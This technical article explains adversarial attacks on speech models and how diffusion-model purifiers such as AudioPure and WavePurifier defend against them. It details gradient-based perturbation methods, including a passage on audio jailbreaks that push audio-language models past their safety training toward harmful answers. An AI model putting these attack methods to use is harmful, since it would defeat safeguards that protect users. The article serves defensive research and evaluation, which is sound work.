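# Purifying adversarial speech with diffusion models and vocoder resynthesis

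## Adversarial speech and the idea of cleaning the input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an audio waveform, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one that an attacker has chosen. The altered recording sounds the same, or nearly the same, to a person. Adversarial purification defends against such changes by using a separate module, the purifier, to rebuild the audio before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. The purifier is meant to remove the perturbation while preserving the speech. Early purifiers were simple signal filters. Later ones are generative models, which learn the patterns of clean speech from large collections of recordings. They include diffusion models, which remove noise step by step, and vocoders and neural codecs, which generate a waveform from a compact description of the sound.

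### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the amplitude at one instant, here on a scale from −1 to 1. A common rate for speech is 16 kHz, or 16,000 samples per second. A neural network maps the samples to an output, and its developers train it by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. They use the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to choose these adjustments. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the waveform instead, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each sample would increase the loss.

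The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one such step and stops. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued from experiments on images that it is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. Each round computes

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

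where $x_i$ is the waveform after $i$ rounds, $y$ the right answer, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ enforces the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make: it pulls any waveform that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker measures the loss against that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

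*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) sets each step at a fifth of the maximum change allowed to a sample, so five steps in the same direction reach the limit. With that limit at 0.01, one of the paper's speaker-identification networks was still 89% accurate after a single-step attack, but the iterated attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

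That 0.01 is an L∞ budget, a cap on the change to any single sample. An L2 budget caps the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole waveform, so the attacker can change a few samples a lot or many samples a little. In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) allowed 0.002 in their L∞ attacks and 0.253 in their L2 attacks. These budgets match in that changing all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip by 0.002 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.253 (0.002 × √16,000). In a 16-bit audio file, 0.002 is about 65 amplitude levels out of 32,768.

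### The systems under attack

Speech-command classifiers, the smallest targets, choose one word from a short list, such as "yes", "stop" or the ten digits. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) made one classifier output a word of their choice in 87% of attempts, without knowing its architecture or weights. An attacker who knows the weights almost always succeeds. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, 20 PGD steps within the 0.002 budget cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 100% to 1%.

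An attacker can gain more by fooling speech recognition, which turns whole sentences into text, but the attack takes more computation. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong transcripts for each, and made the recognizer DeepSpeech output the exact target every time. They sent gradients back through the whole system, including the stage that turns the waveform into frequency features. They minimized the perturbation's size and the loss together, rather than fixing a budget in advance, and tightened the cap on loudness until the attack no longer worked. The perturbations averaged 31 decibels (dB) below the recording, so their peak was roughly a thirty-fifth of the speech's peak. The attack also made the recognizer transcribe classical music as speech, and speech as silence.

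These perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made some that survived simulated room distortions. Separately, they hid perturbations where louder speech sounds mask them, and kept a 100% success rate. A limit on perturbation size is therefore only a rough guide to what a listener notices.

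The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words the person said. A purifier can lower the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal, and still leave a high word error rate, because it can stop the attacker's sentence from appearing but leave the transcript garbled. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, ran attacked recordings from the Common Voice dataset through simple filters and found that about three quarters of the transcription error remained.

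Speaker verification decides whether two recordings come from the same person by computing a similarity score and accepting the match if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects fewer genuine speakers but accepts more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally frequent. Lower is better, and 50% is no better than chance. Joshi and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 2.20% on clean speech. An iterative attack with an L∞ budget of 0.0001, about three levels of a 16-bit file, raised it to 48.89%.

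Audio-language models take speech as input and answer in text or speech, and an attacker may want an answer that the model's safety training should prevent. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) used PGD to push models toward a reply that opens by agreeing ("Sure, here is how to...") and found that a model then tends to go on complying. They measured loudness by signal-to-noise ratio, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the speech's energy divided by the perturbation's. At 60 dB the speech has a million times the energy of the perturbation. (Carlini and Wagner compared peaks, so their decibel figures are not directly comparable.) The attack succeeded on 93–97% of harmful questions that the models had at first answered safely, at average ratios of 62–68 dB. Random noise with more than a thousand times the energy of these perturbations succeeded on fewer than 8%, so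 the attack's success depended on the computed pattern rather than on loudness. The models tested were research models built on language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about later systems.

That contrast depends on how firmly a model already refuses. SpeechGPT, a public model with less reliable safety training, gave harmful answers to about a fifth of such questions when only random noise was added.

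### Perturbations and spoken requests

An audio-language model can also receive a harmful request with no perturbation in it. Someone may ask directly, or wrap the question in a story or role-play until the model complies. The harm is then in the words, which even a perfect purifier would leave intact.

Purification targets computed perturbations. If it removes one from a recording of someone asking how to rob a bank, the request is still there, and the model has to refuse it. So a purifier can at best be expected to restore the model's ordinary behavior on clean audio. Carlini and Wagner's music clips are the kind of attack a purifier is meant to handle, since the command exists only in the perturbation and a listener would hear no words.

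### What the attacker knows

A defense's success rate means little without information about what the attacker knew. Three levels of attacker knowledge matter for purification.

A black-box attacker, who has no access to the model's internals, can query the model with recordings and observe its outputs, or compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the target. One query-based attack, FAKEBOB, cut the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' undefended digit classifier to 21%. Transfer is less reliable. Perturbations computed on a different kind of network had no effect on Joshi and colleagues' speaker-identification systems, and those transferred between Peri and colleagues' related audio-language models succeeded in 0–20% of cases. An attacker can improve the odds by using several substitutes at once, as *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition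 Systems* (2024) does without querying the target.

An attacker who knows the model but not the purifier computes gradients through the model alone. Nearly any change to the resulting audio can make the attack fail, so testing against this attacker makes a defense look stronger than it is. When Yang and colleagues applied rounding, smoothing or downsampling to the input of a speech command classifier, the success rate of an attack that didn't account for these steps fell from 84% to between 2% and 3%.

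An adaptive attacker also knows the purifier and computes the perturbation through both the purifier and the model it protects, using methods that depend on the purifier's design. Wu and colleagues tested the same kinds of filters (smoothing, downsampling and frequency filters) against 100 adaptive PGD steps and found accuracy of 1% or less, the same as with no defense. Joshi and colleagues left non-adaptive attacks out of their study for this reason. Assuming an adaptive attacker is also prudent in practice, because purifiers are often built from public parts. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a diffusion model whose weights anyone can download.

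### Training, detecting or cleaning

Purification competes with two older kinds of defense. Adversarial training changes the model. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. In practice PGD attacks the model throughout training, and the model learns from the results. This gives real protection against the attacks it trained on, at a price. A speaker-identification model that Joshi and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.001 kept 90% accuracy under iterative attacks of that size but only 20% at ten times the size. Training at the larger budget raised the 20% to 39% and cut accuracy on clean speech from 97% to 71%.

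Detection methods leave the model unchanged and are meant to reject attacked recordings. Yang and colleagues transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two transcripts agree for ordinary speech but often differ for attacked speech. Their detector ranked an attacked clip as more suspicious than a clean one about 93% of the time, but every example from the zero-query attack later got past this kind of test. *WaveGuard* (2021) compares transcripts from before and after a transformation of the audio. Even with a perfect detector, a speaker whose recording is rejected gets no answer, so an attacker who can tamper with the audio can still block the service.

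A purifier always passes audio on to the model, and using one does not require retraining the model or knowing the attack in advance. But it processes every recording, and nearly all recordings are clean, so any effect on speech quality and response time reaches all users.

### From filters to generative models

Every purifier relies on an assumption about how clean speech differs from adversarial speech, and researchers have developed the method largely by looking for better assumptions.

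The filters that Yang and colleagues borrowed from image defenses rely on few assumptions. Rounding each sample to a multiple of 256 levels, for example, relies on the perturbation being smaller than the rounding step, which was true of their command-classifier attack (at most 5 levels). Smoothing replaces a sample with the average or median of its neighbors, and relies on clean speech varying gradually from one sample to the next. Downsampling from 16 to 8 kHz and back removes everything above 4 kHz, and relies on recognition working without it. None of these filters stops an attacker from making a larger, smoother or lower-pitched perturbation. Carlini and Wagner had already found that slight random noise undoes their quietest examples, but that they could build examples that survive such noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder.

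A learned model can represent clean speech in more detail. One early candidate was the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the assumption that the reconstruction will resemble natural examples. In tests by Yang and colleagues on the LibriSpeech dataset, it increased the error on clean recordings almost tenfold and barely lowered the error on attacked ones.

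*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) made the assumption explicit for images. Its generator $G$ turns a short random vector $z$ into an image, and training pushes its outputs toward the distribution of clean data, so clean inputs should lie close to something $G$ can produce and attacked inputs farther away. The defense uses gradient descent from several random starting points to find the $z$ that minimizes $\|G(z)-x\|^2$, then passes $G(z)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. For speech, the assumption that the generator can closely reproduce clean inputs is the weak point. Joshi and colleagues found that the generator's spectrograms (tables of sound energy by time and frequency) were over-smoothed, and had to blend them half and half with the originals to keep clean accuracy at 96%. Under an iterative attack with a budget of 0.001, accuracy was 24%.

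Vocoder purifiers assume instead that a representation of sound modeled on human hearing preserves the speech but leaves little room for an inaudible perturbation. The results in *WaveGuard* support this assumption, at least for detection. Adaptive attackers could evade naive filters with inaudible changes, but they needed audible changes to evade transformations that reduced the audio to perceptual features and rebuilt it.

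In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, a method for images that adds random noise to the input and uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation, instead of searching for a nearby clean example. The method assumes that an imperceptible perturbation can be treated as noise, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) states plainly. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked data become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. They also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, and part of that bound grows with the noise. The noise must therefore be large enough to mask the perturbation and small enough to leave the content recognizable. Neither result guarantees that such an amount exists for a particular input, so the evidence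 for the method has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, DiffPure beat the best adversarial training against a standard suite of attacks, by up to 5.4 percentage points on the small images of CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. But *DiffAttack* (2023) presented a successful attack designed specifically for diffusion purifiers. By then, Wu and colleagues had applied the method to speech, using a diffusion model that works directly on the waveform.

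## How a diffusion model purifies a waveform

AudioPure (Wu et al., ICLR 2023) applies DiffPure's method to sound. It adds noise to a recording, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

AudioPure's diffusion model is DiffWave, which Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020) built to generate speech from pure noise. AudioPure uses their published weights unchanged. This version was trained on about 31,000 one-second recordings of digits spoken by 2,032 people. Wu and colleagues test AudioPure on digits from the same collection, so the purifier's training matches its task about as closely as possible.

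### Adding the noise

A diffusion model has a noise schedule, a list of small variances $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$, one per step. (The square root of a variance is the standard deviation, the noise's typical size.) Step $n$ shrinks the waveform slightly and adds Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve:

$$x_n = \sqrt{1-\beta_n}\;x_{n-1} + \sqrt{\beta_n}\;z_n$$

DiffWave adds noise in 200 steps, after which little of the original waveform remains. The variance of the noise added at step $n$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, so $\beta_n = 0.0001 \times n$.

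Adding Gaussian noise several times is the same as adding a larger amount once, so a purifier can jump straight to its purification step $n^*$, the point in the schedule where it stops adding noise:

$$x_{n^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\;z, \qquad \bar\alpha_{n} = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_{n})$$

Here $x$ is the incoming recording, attacked or not, and $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. AudioPure's default is $n^*=3$.

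One second of speech at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples. Suppose a perturbation changes each of them by the full L∞ budget of 0.002. For three diffusion steps, $\bar\alpha_3 = 0.9999 \times 0.9998 \times 0.9997 \approx 0.9994$, so AudioPure multiplies every sample by 0.9997 and adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.0245. This noise is plainly audible as a hiss. Its standard deviation is about 800 levels of a 16-bit file, or 12 times the perturbation's change to each sample. Over the whole clip, the noise has an L2 length of about 3.1, compared with 0.253 for the perturbation, and about 150 times as much energy.

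Adding noise leaves the perturbation in the waveform but scales it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) derived this in *WavePurifier* by adding the same noise to a clean recording and its attacked version, then subtracting one from the other. They take this scaling as the reason why forward noising removes perturbations. The perturbation does vanish in the limit of endless noising, but after three steps it keeps 99.97% of its size. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, found that the scaling alone gives no protection, while the noise alone protects nearly as well as the full purifier.

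### Taking it out again

DiffWave's neural network, $\epsilon_\theta$, estimates the noise in a noisy waveform. To train it, Kong and colleagues took clean recordings, added the noise of a randomly chosen step $n$, and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error of the estimate:

$$\big\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\epsilon,\; n\big)\big\|^2$$

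To generate speech, DiffWave starts from pure noise and works back through all 200 steps. AudioPure runs a truncated version of this reverse process, which starts from the noised recording at step $n^*$ and goes back only $n^*$ steps. Each one computes

$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}}\left(x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\right) + \sqrt{\tilde\beta_n}\;z$$

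The bracket subtracts part of the estimated noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise, whose variance $\tilde\beta_n$ matters a good deal for audio.

Continue the example, and suppose that the network's estimates are perfect. The waveform starts with noise of standard deviation 0.0245. The first reverse step subtracts half of it, which leaves 0.0122, and adds fresh noise of 0.0122. Independent noises combine by their squares, so the total is 0.0173, exactly the level that belongs to step 2 of the schedule. The next step subtracts two thirds and adds 0.0082, for a total of 0.0100, the level of step 1. The last step subtracts the rest. (As printed, the formulas add fresh noise here too, which implementations of diffusion models usually leave out.)

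In practice, the network's noise estimate is imperfect. Its input is the sum of speech, perturbation and noise, so the estimate can include some of the perturbation. Denoising removes that part along with the noise but leaves any part that fits the network's model of speech.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate can include sounds other than the noise used in training. Kong and colleagues mixed six kinds of noise, including a running tap and an exercise bike, into test digits and fed the mixtures into the reverse process at step 25. They present the outputs as examples of denoising by a model that was not trained for the task, but they provide audio samples rather than measurements. Everyday noises are also easier to remove than a pattern that an attacker has computed to fool the classifier.

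### Two corrections for audio

Wu and colleagues first tried the reverse process that Nie and colleagues had used for images in DiffPure. The output still contained a lot of noise, and the classifier's accuracy dropped. They traced the problem to two settings.

One was the variance of the fresh noise. DiffPure's reverse process uses $\beta_n$ itself, whereas Kong and colleagues trained DiffWave with the smaller

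$$\tilde\beta_n = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_{n-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\beta_n$$

Earlier work on image generation found that either choice of variance gives similar results, but Wu and colleagues found that with DiffWave the larger variance makes the output noisy.

The schedule may explain why a purifier would be especially sensitive to the choice of variance. For small $n$ the ratio of the two variances is about $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is a third at step 2 and a half at step 3. By step 100 the ratio is 0.98. The choice therefore hardly matters for most of a generator's 200 steps, but AudioPure runs only the few steps where it matters most. In the example, the larger variance would leave noise of 0.0212 after the first reverse step instead of 0.0173. The network would then subtract too little at step 2, because Kong and colleagues trained it on the lower noise level for that step.

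The other setting was the noise schedule. DiffPure treats time as continuous and approximates $\bar\alpha$ by the exponential of an integral. This is accurate for a schedule with many tiny steps, but DiffWave has only 200, and the approximation is worst near the start, where purification happens. The obvious conversion multiplies the schedule's values by 200 and spreads them over one unit of time, but the formula then overstates the noise variance by about 25% at step 3 and 50% at step 1. Wu and colleagues dropped the approximation and took $\beta_n$ and $\bar\alpha_n$ from DiffWave's schedule.

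Both corrections keep the noise at each step at the level the network was trained on. Neither is specific to attacks, and anyone who moves a purifier to a new diffusion model has to check both.

### From purified waveform to label

After purification, the system converts the waveform to a mel spectrogram, a spectrogram with frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitch. The classifier $F$ reads the spectrogram and picks a digit:

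$$\text{output} = F\big(\text{Wave2Mel}(\text{Purifier}(x, n^*))\big)$$

Wu and colleagues put the same purifier in front of four spectrogram classifiers of different designs and one classifier that takes waveforms directly as input. Under 70 iterations of an adaptive PGD attack with a budget of 0.002, the spectrogram classifiers kept 79–85% accuracy and the waveform classifier kept 70%. Without the purifier, all five had 12% accuracy or less. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean digits by at most four percentage points.

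The diffusion model is not fully portable. Wu and colleagues trained DiffWave further on a second dataset before using it to defend that data, which consists of four spoken keywords in clips of 0.48 to 1.92 seconds. With the defense, accuracy was 91% on clean clips and 61% under a ten-iteration attack, compared with 100% and 0% without it. The method can therefore handle clips of varying length, but it protected these keywords much less well than the digits.

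### What the divergence theorem proves

The usual theoretical argument for diffusion purification is a theorem by Nie and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues restate for audio. It concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

which measures how strongly, on average, a sample from distribution $p$ counts as evidence that it came from $p$ and not from $q$. It is zero only if the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Let $p$ be the distribution of clean recordings, $q$ that of attacked ones, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ the same distributions after noising up to time $t$. Then

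$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D(p_t\,\|\,q_t) \le 0$$

with equality only when $p_t = q_t$. More noise always brings the two distributions closer together.

*LoRID* (2024) gives a short proof for schedules with separate steps, like DiffWave's. The divergence before a noising step equals the divergence after it plus a remainder, which is the information that the step has hidden:

$$D(p_n\|q_n) = D(p_{n+1}\|q_{n+1}) + D\big(p(x_n|x_{n+1})\,\|\,q(x_n|x_{n+1})\big)$$

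The remainder is itself a divergence and so cannot be negative.

The proof uses no facts about speech or the attack, which is a reason to doubt how much protection it can guarantee. Any processing that treats clean and attacked recordings alike either reduces the divergence or leaves it unchanged. This includes the smoothing and downsampling filters, despite which adaptive attackers reduced accuracy to 1%. Gaussian noise always reduces the divergence, but the theorem does not specify how much it has fallen by a given step.

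For a single known recording one can calculate it. After noising, the clean and attacked versions are two Gaussian clouds of the same width whose centers lie $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\|\delta\|$ apart, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Their divergence is

$$D = \frac{\bar\alpha\,\|\delta\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)} = \frac{0.9994 \times 0.064}{2 \times 0.0006} \approx 53 \text{ nats}$$

Noising reduces the divergence from infinity to 53 nats, which is still large. An observer who knew both versions and saw one of them after three steps of noise would misidentify it about once in eight million tries. Each sample carries only a little evidence, since the noise there is 12 times larger than the perturbation, but the evidence adds up over 16,000 samples. Bringing the divergence below 1 nat would take about 25 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.18, far more than AudioPure can use without losing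 the speech.

The theorem is about whole populations of recordings, and the classifier does not have the clean recording to compare with. The divergence between the populations is at most the average for individual recordings and may be much smaller, but a small population divergence would not help much. If an attack turned every "three" into a perfect "five" and vice versa, and the two digits were equally common, the attacked recordings as a group could match the clean ones exactly, with zero divergence, and the classifier would get every one of them wrong. *LoRID* notes that its version of the theorem describes purification only at the level of distributions, and Guo and colleagues turned to individual samples because the divergence result does not cover them.

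Nie and colleagues' upper bound on the distance between the purified input and the clean one does concern individual inputs. It holds with high probability:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\bar\alpha}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2$$

$C_1$ is slightly more than the square root of twice the number of samples, $C_2$ depends on the network, and $\gamma$ grows with the noise. The bound is never below $\|\delta\|$, the distance before purification, and it is tightest with no purification. In the example, the first term is 0.253 and the second is about 4.4, so under the theorem the purified clip could be more than eighteen times as far from the clean recording as the attacked clip was.

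This weakness lies in the method and not only in the proof, because on images purification moves inputs away from the originals. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured an average L2 distance to the clean image of 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it, on CIFAR-10. The purified images as a group did move closer to the clean ones, as the theorem suggests, but across purifiers and purification steps, a closer match did not reliably mean better protection.

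Liu and Wei offer a different explanation. When they fixed the purifier's random noise and fed it many slightly altered copies of one image, the cloud of copies shrank to about a quarter of its original radius. The purifier moved all the copies a long way, but to nearly the same place, so a perturbation made less difference to the output. The strength of this compression predicted how much robustness remained under fixed noise.

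*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the protection mainly to randomness, which keeps attackers from finding the best direction. When the attacker knew every random number the purifier would draw, the purifier lost most of its robustness. A purifier that drew random numbers only in the forward half lost nearly all of its robustness when the attacker knew them. If the protection came mainly from the shrinking divergence, this knowledge should have mattered much less, because the amount of noise was the same. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds, again on images, that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect perturbations and rarely reverse them.

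All this evidence comes from images, and speech may differ. Still, it fits the calculation for the one-second clip, where three steps of noise leave the perturbation almost intact and, in principle, easy to detect. This suggests that AudioPure makes the perturbation less effective rather than strictly removing it.

### How much noise to add

Wu and colleagues varied both the purification step and the L∞ budget of a ten-iteration PGD attack. The first two rows below follow from the schedule and formula above, and the other rows give the accuracy they measured, in percent.

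| Purification step $n^*$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0173 | 0.0245 | 0.0387 | 0.0529 | 0.0741 |
| Divergence at budget 0.002, nats | infinite | 320 | 107 | 53 | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| Accuracy, budget 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
| Accuracy, budget 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| Accuracy, budget 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
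| Accuracy, budget 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

At the smallest perturbation budget, a single diffusion step works best, with 94% accuracy, while ten steps give only 67%. At a budget of 0.016, one step is useless and five work best, with 69% accuracy. This is expected, because more steps mask more of the perturbation but preserve less of the speech.

Accuracy seems to depend on the size of the noise relative to the perturbation. Where the two were about equal, as with one step at 0.008 or two steps at 0.016, accuracy was between 21% and 27%. The best setting in each row has noise between 2.4 and 5 times the budget. The best noise level grew more slowly than the budget, rising about fourfold when the budget increased eightfold.

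The results in the table are also evidence against the divergence as an explanation. At a budget of 0.002, as the number of steps increases from one to ten, accuracy falls steadily and the divergence falls from 320 nats to 6. With five steps at 0.016, the divergence is about 1,360 nats, but accuracy is slightly higher than with ten steps at 0.002.

At ten steps, accuracy stays between 63% and 68% while the perturbation budget grows eightfold, which suggests that the purifier itself does damage. *NADD* (2026) uses a toy distribution with two peaks to show how this can happen. After enough noise is added, a point from one peak can land where the reverse process leads to the other. For speech, this would mean that a "five" comes out as a clean, natural-sounding "nine", and a listener could not hear that anything had gone wrong.

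Damage is probably only part of the explanation, though. In a separate test with five steps, AudioPure still classified 96% of clean digits correctly, compared with 84% of digits attacked at 0.002. Attacks may more easily cause misclassifications when the purifier has blurred the speech.

The range of useful steps may be narrow partly because of the type of noise schedule. DiffWave's schedule is variance-preserving, so it shrinks the signal as it adds noise. *Purify++* (2023) argues that such schedules reach pure noise too quickly and leave few steps useful for purification. In its test on images of handwritten digits, a schedule that adds noise without shrinking the signal gave similar robustness at nearly every step. It is unclear whether this would hold for waveforms, since the amount of noise that speech can tolerate does not depend on how the steps are numbered.

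A defender does not know the attacker's budget and must choose the number of steps in advance. Three steps is a reasonable compromise. Accuracy is five percentage points lower at the smallest budget, but it is 85% at 0.008, compared with 27% for a single step. Wu and colleagues also tested five steps against much larger budgets and found accuracy of 67% at 0.02, 42% at 0.03 and zero at 0.05. By 0.03 the attack distorts the audio noticeably, so it would no longer be hidden.

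An attack of ten iterations is fairly weak, however. With three steps and a budget of 0.002, accuracy fell from 89% to 84% when the attack ran for 70 iterations or more. The 94% accuracy for a single step was measured only against the ten-iteration attack. A longer attack might well lower it by more than five points, because a single step adds so little noise.

### Waveform or spectrogram

The classifier's input is a spectrogram, which is a kind of image, so an image diffusion model could purify the spectrogram instead of the waveform. Wu and colleagues also tried this. They trained an image model, DiffSpec, on mel spectrograms of the same digits with the same 200-step schedule, and placed it between the spectrogram conversion and the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent under adaptive PGD attacks of 10 and 100 iterations.

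| Purifier works on | Clean | L∞, 10 | L∞, 100 | L2, 10 | L2, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (DiffWave) | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Spectrogram (DiffSpec) | 99 | 92 | 71 | 74 | 49 |

The spectrogram purifier is slightly better than the waveform purifier on clean speech and under the ten-iteration L∞ attack, but it loses ground as the number of iterations grows. Under the longest L2 attack, it keeps 49% accuracy, compared with 84% for the waveform purifier.

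Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram purifier has much less information to work with because converting the audio to a spectrogram compresses it. A mel spectrogram discards phase, the exact timing of the sound waves, along with fine detail in pitch. A model that takes the full waveform as input can use this information when it separates speech from everything else.

I doubt that this explanation is enough. The classifier reads a mel spectrogram with either purifier, so the discarded information never reaches it. Discarding information can also help a defense, which is the assumption behind vocoder purifiers. The explanation also doesn't account for why the spectrogram purifier did 22 points worse under L2 attacks than under L∞ attacks, while the waveform purifier ended at 84% under both.

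Differences in network design and training could also explain the result, since DiffWave was trained for one million steps and DiffSpec for 80,000. The same noise schedule may purify the two inputs with different strength, because noise of 0.0245 covers up different things in a waveform than in a spectrogram. A fair test would tune the purification step separately for each. The experiment shows that an image purifier applied to spectrograms can appear to work and then fail under a longer attack, but it doesn't establish whether the spectrogram itself causes the failure.

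The waveform result also needs confirmation. An unsigned, undated web page, *Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, lists a rerun of AudioPure on spoken digits that kept 63% accuracy under 100 iterations of the L∞ attack and 29% under the L2 attack. Wu and colleagues reported 84% for both. The page does not give its attack budgets, so the gap may only reflect a stronger attack, and an unsigned, undated page cannot overturn a conference paper.

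## Diffusion purifiers for full sentences and speaker identity

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on single-word clips shorter than two seconds. Most speech systems receive longer recordings, where more can go wrong.

The length of full sentences is a fairly small problem for diffusion purifiers. DiffWave applies the same filters at every point of a waveform, so it can process a recording of any length. Some purifiers instead use image diffusion models on spectrograms. These models need inputs of a fixed size, so the purifier has to cut a sentence into windows and join the results.

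Full sentences are harder to purify than single digits. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, and a somewhat blurred "five" is usually still closer to "five" than to any other digit. A speech recognizer can write any sequence of letters, so damage to any sound can change, drop or add a word. For speaker verification, the words hardly matter, but the details that distinguish one voice from similar voices have to survive, and a diffusion model trained on many speakers may smooth them away.

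### AudioPure on whole sentences

In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) put AudioPure's purifier in front of a sentence recognizer. The purifier takes a waveform and returns a waveform. Its diffusion model is unconditioned, so it gets no extra information about the speech. They used the same published DiffWave weights as AudioPure, so the model had apparently learned from single spoken digits.

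They took 900 English sentences from the Common Voice dataset, 300 each of 1–2, 3–4 and 6–7 seconds, and attacked the recognizer DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method. Each length group had one target sentence, such as "open all doors" for the short ones. An attack succeeded if DeepSpeech output the target exactly. The table gives the results for the 3–4 second sentences, in percent. Character accuracy is 100 minus the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts letters.

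| Purification step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 90.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character accuracy, clean | 86 | 76 | 67 | 61 | 56 | 51 |
| Character accuracy, attacked | 21 | 35 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 46 |

Two diffusion steps stopped every attack at all three lengths, but the transcripts of the attacked sentences were still mostly wrong. At five steps, the error rates for clean and attacked sentences differed by only five points, so the purifier itself caused most of the remaining error. With the same number of steps, AudioPure had still classified 96% of clean digits correctly.

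The damage from purification also depends on the recognizer. A single step made DeepSpeech, an old recognizer, ten points worse on clean speech. Bai and colleagues found in 2026 that a single AudioPure step did not raise the word error rate of Whisper, a newer recognizer, on clean read speech.

The attack success rate of zero is weak evidence of security because slight random noise alone defeats Carlini and Wagner's quietest perturbations, and the attacker in this experiment did not account for the purifier.

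Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier as a detector. They transcribed each recording with and without two steps of purification, and flagged it if the character error rate between the two transcripts was above 57%. This caught 94–98% of the attacked sentences but flagged 19–24% of the clean ones, because purification often changes the transcript of clean speech too.

### WavePurifier and frequency bands

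Guo and colleagues designed WavePurifier for sentences from the start. Its input is a spectrogram, cut into windows of 256 × 256 values. The purifier is an image diffusion model that they fine-tuned on spectrograms of clean speech, again without conditioning. They join the purified windows, combine them with the phase of the incoming recording to get a waveform, and then run ordinary noise reduction. The diffusion stage therefore does not change any part of the perturbation in the phase. Smaller windows of 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 gave more transcription errors, which suggests that the model needs context to restore speech.

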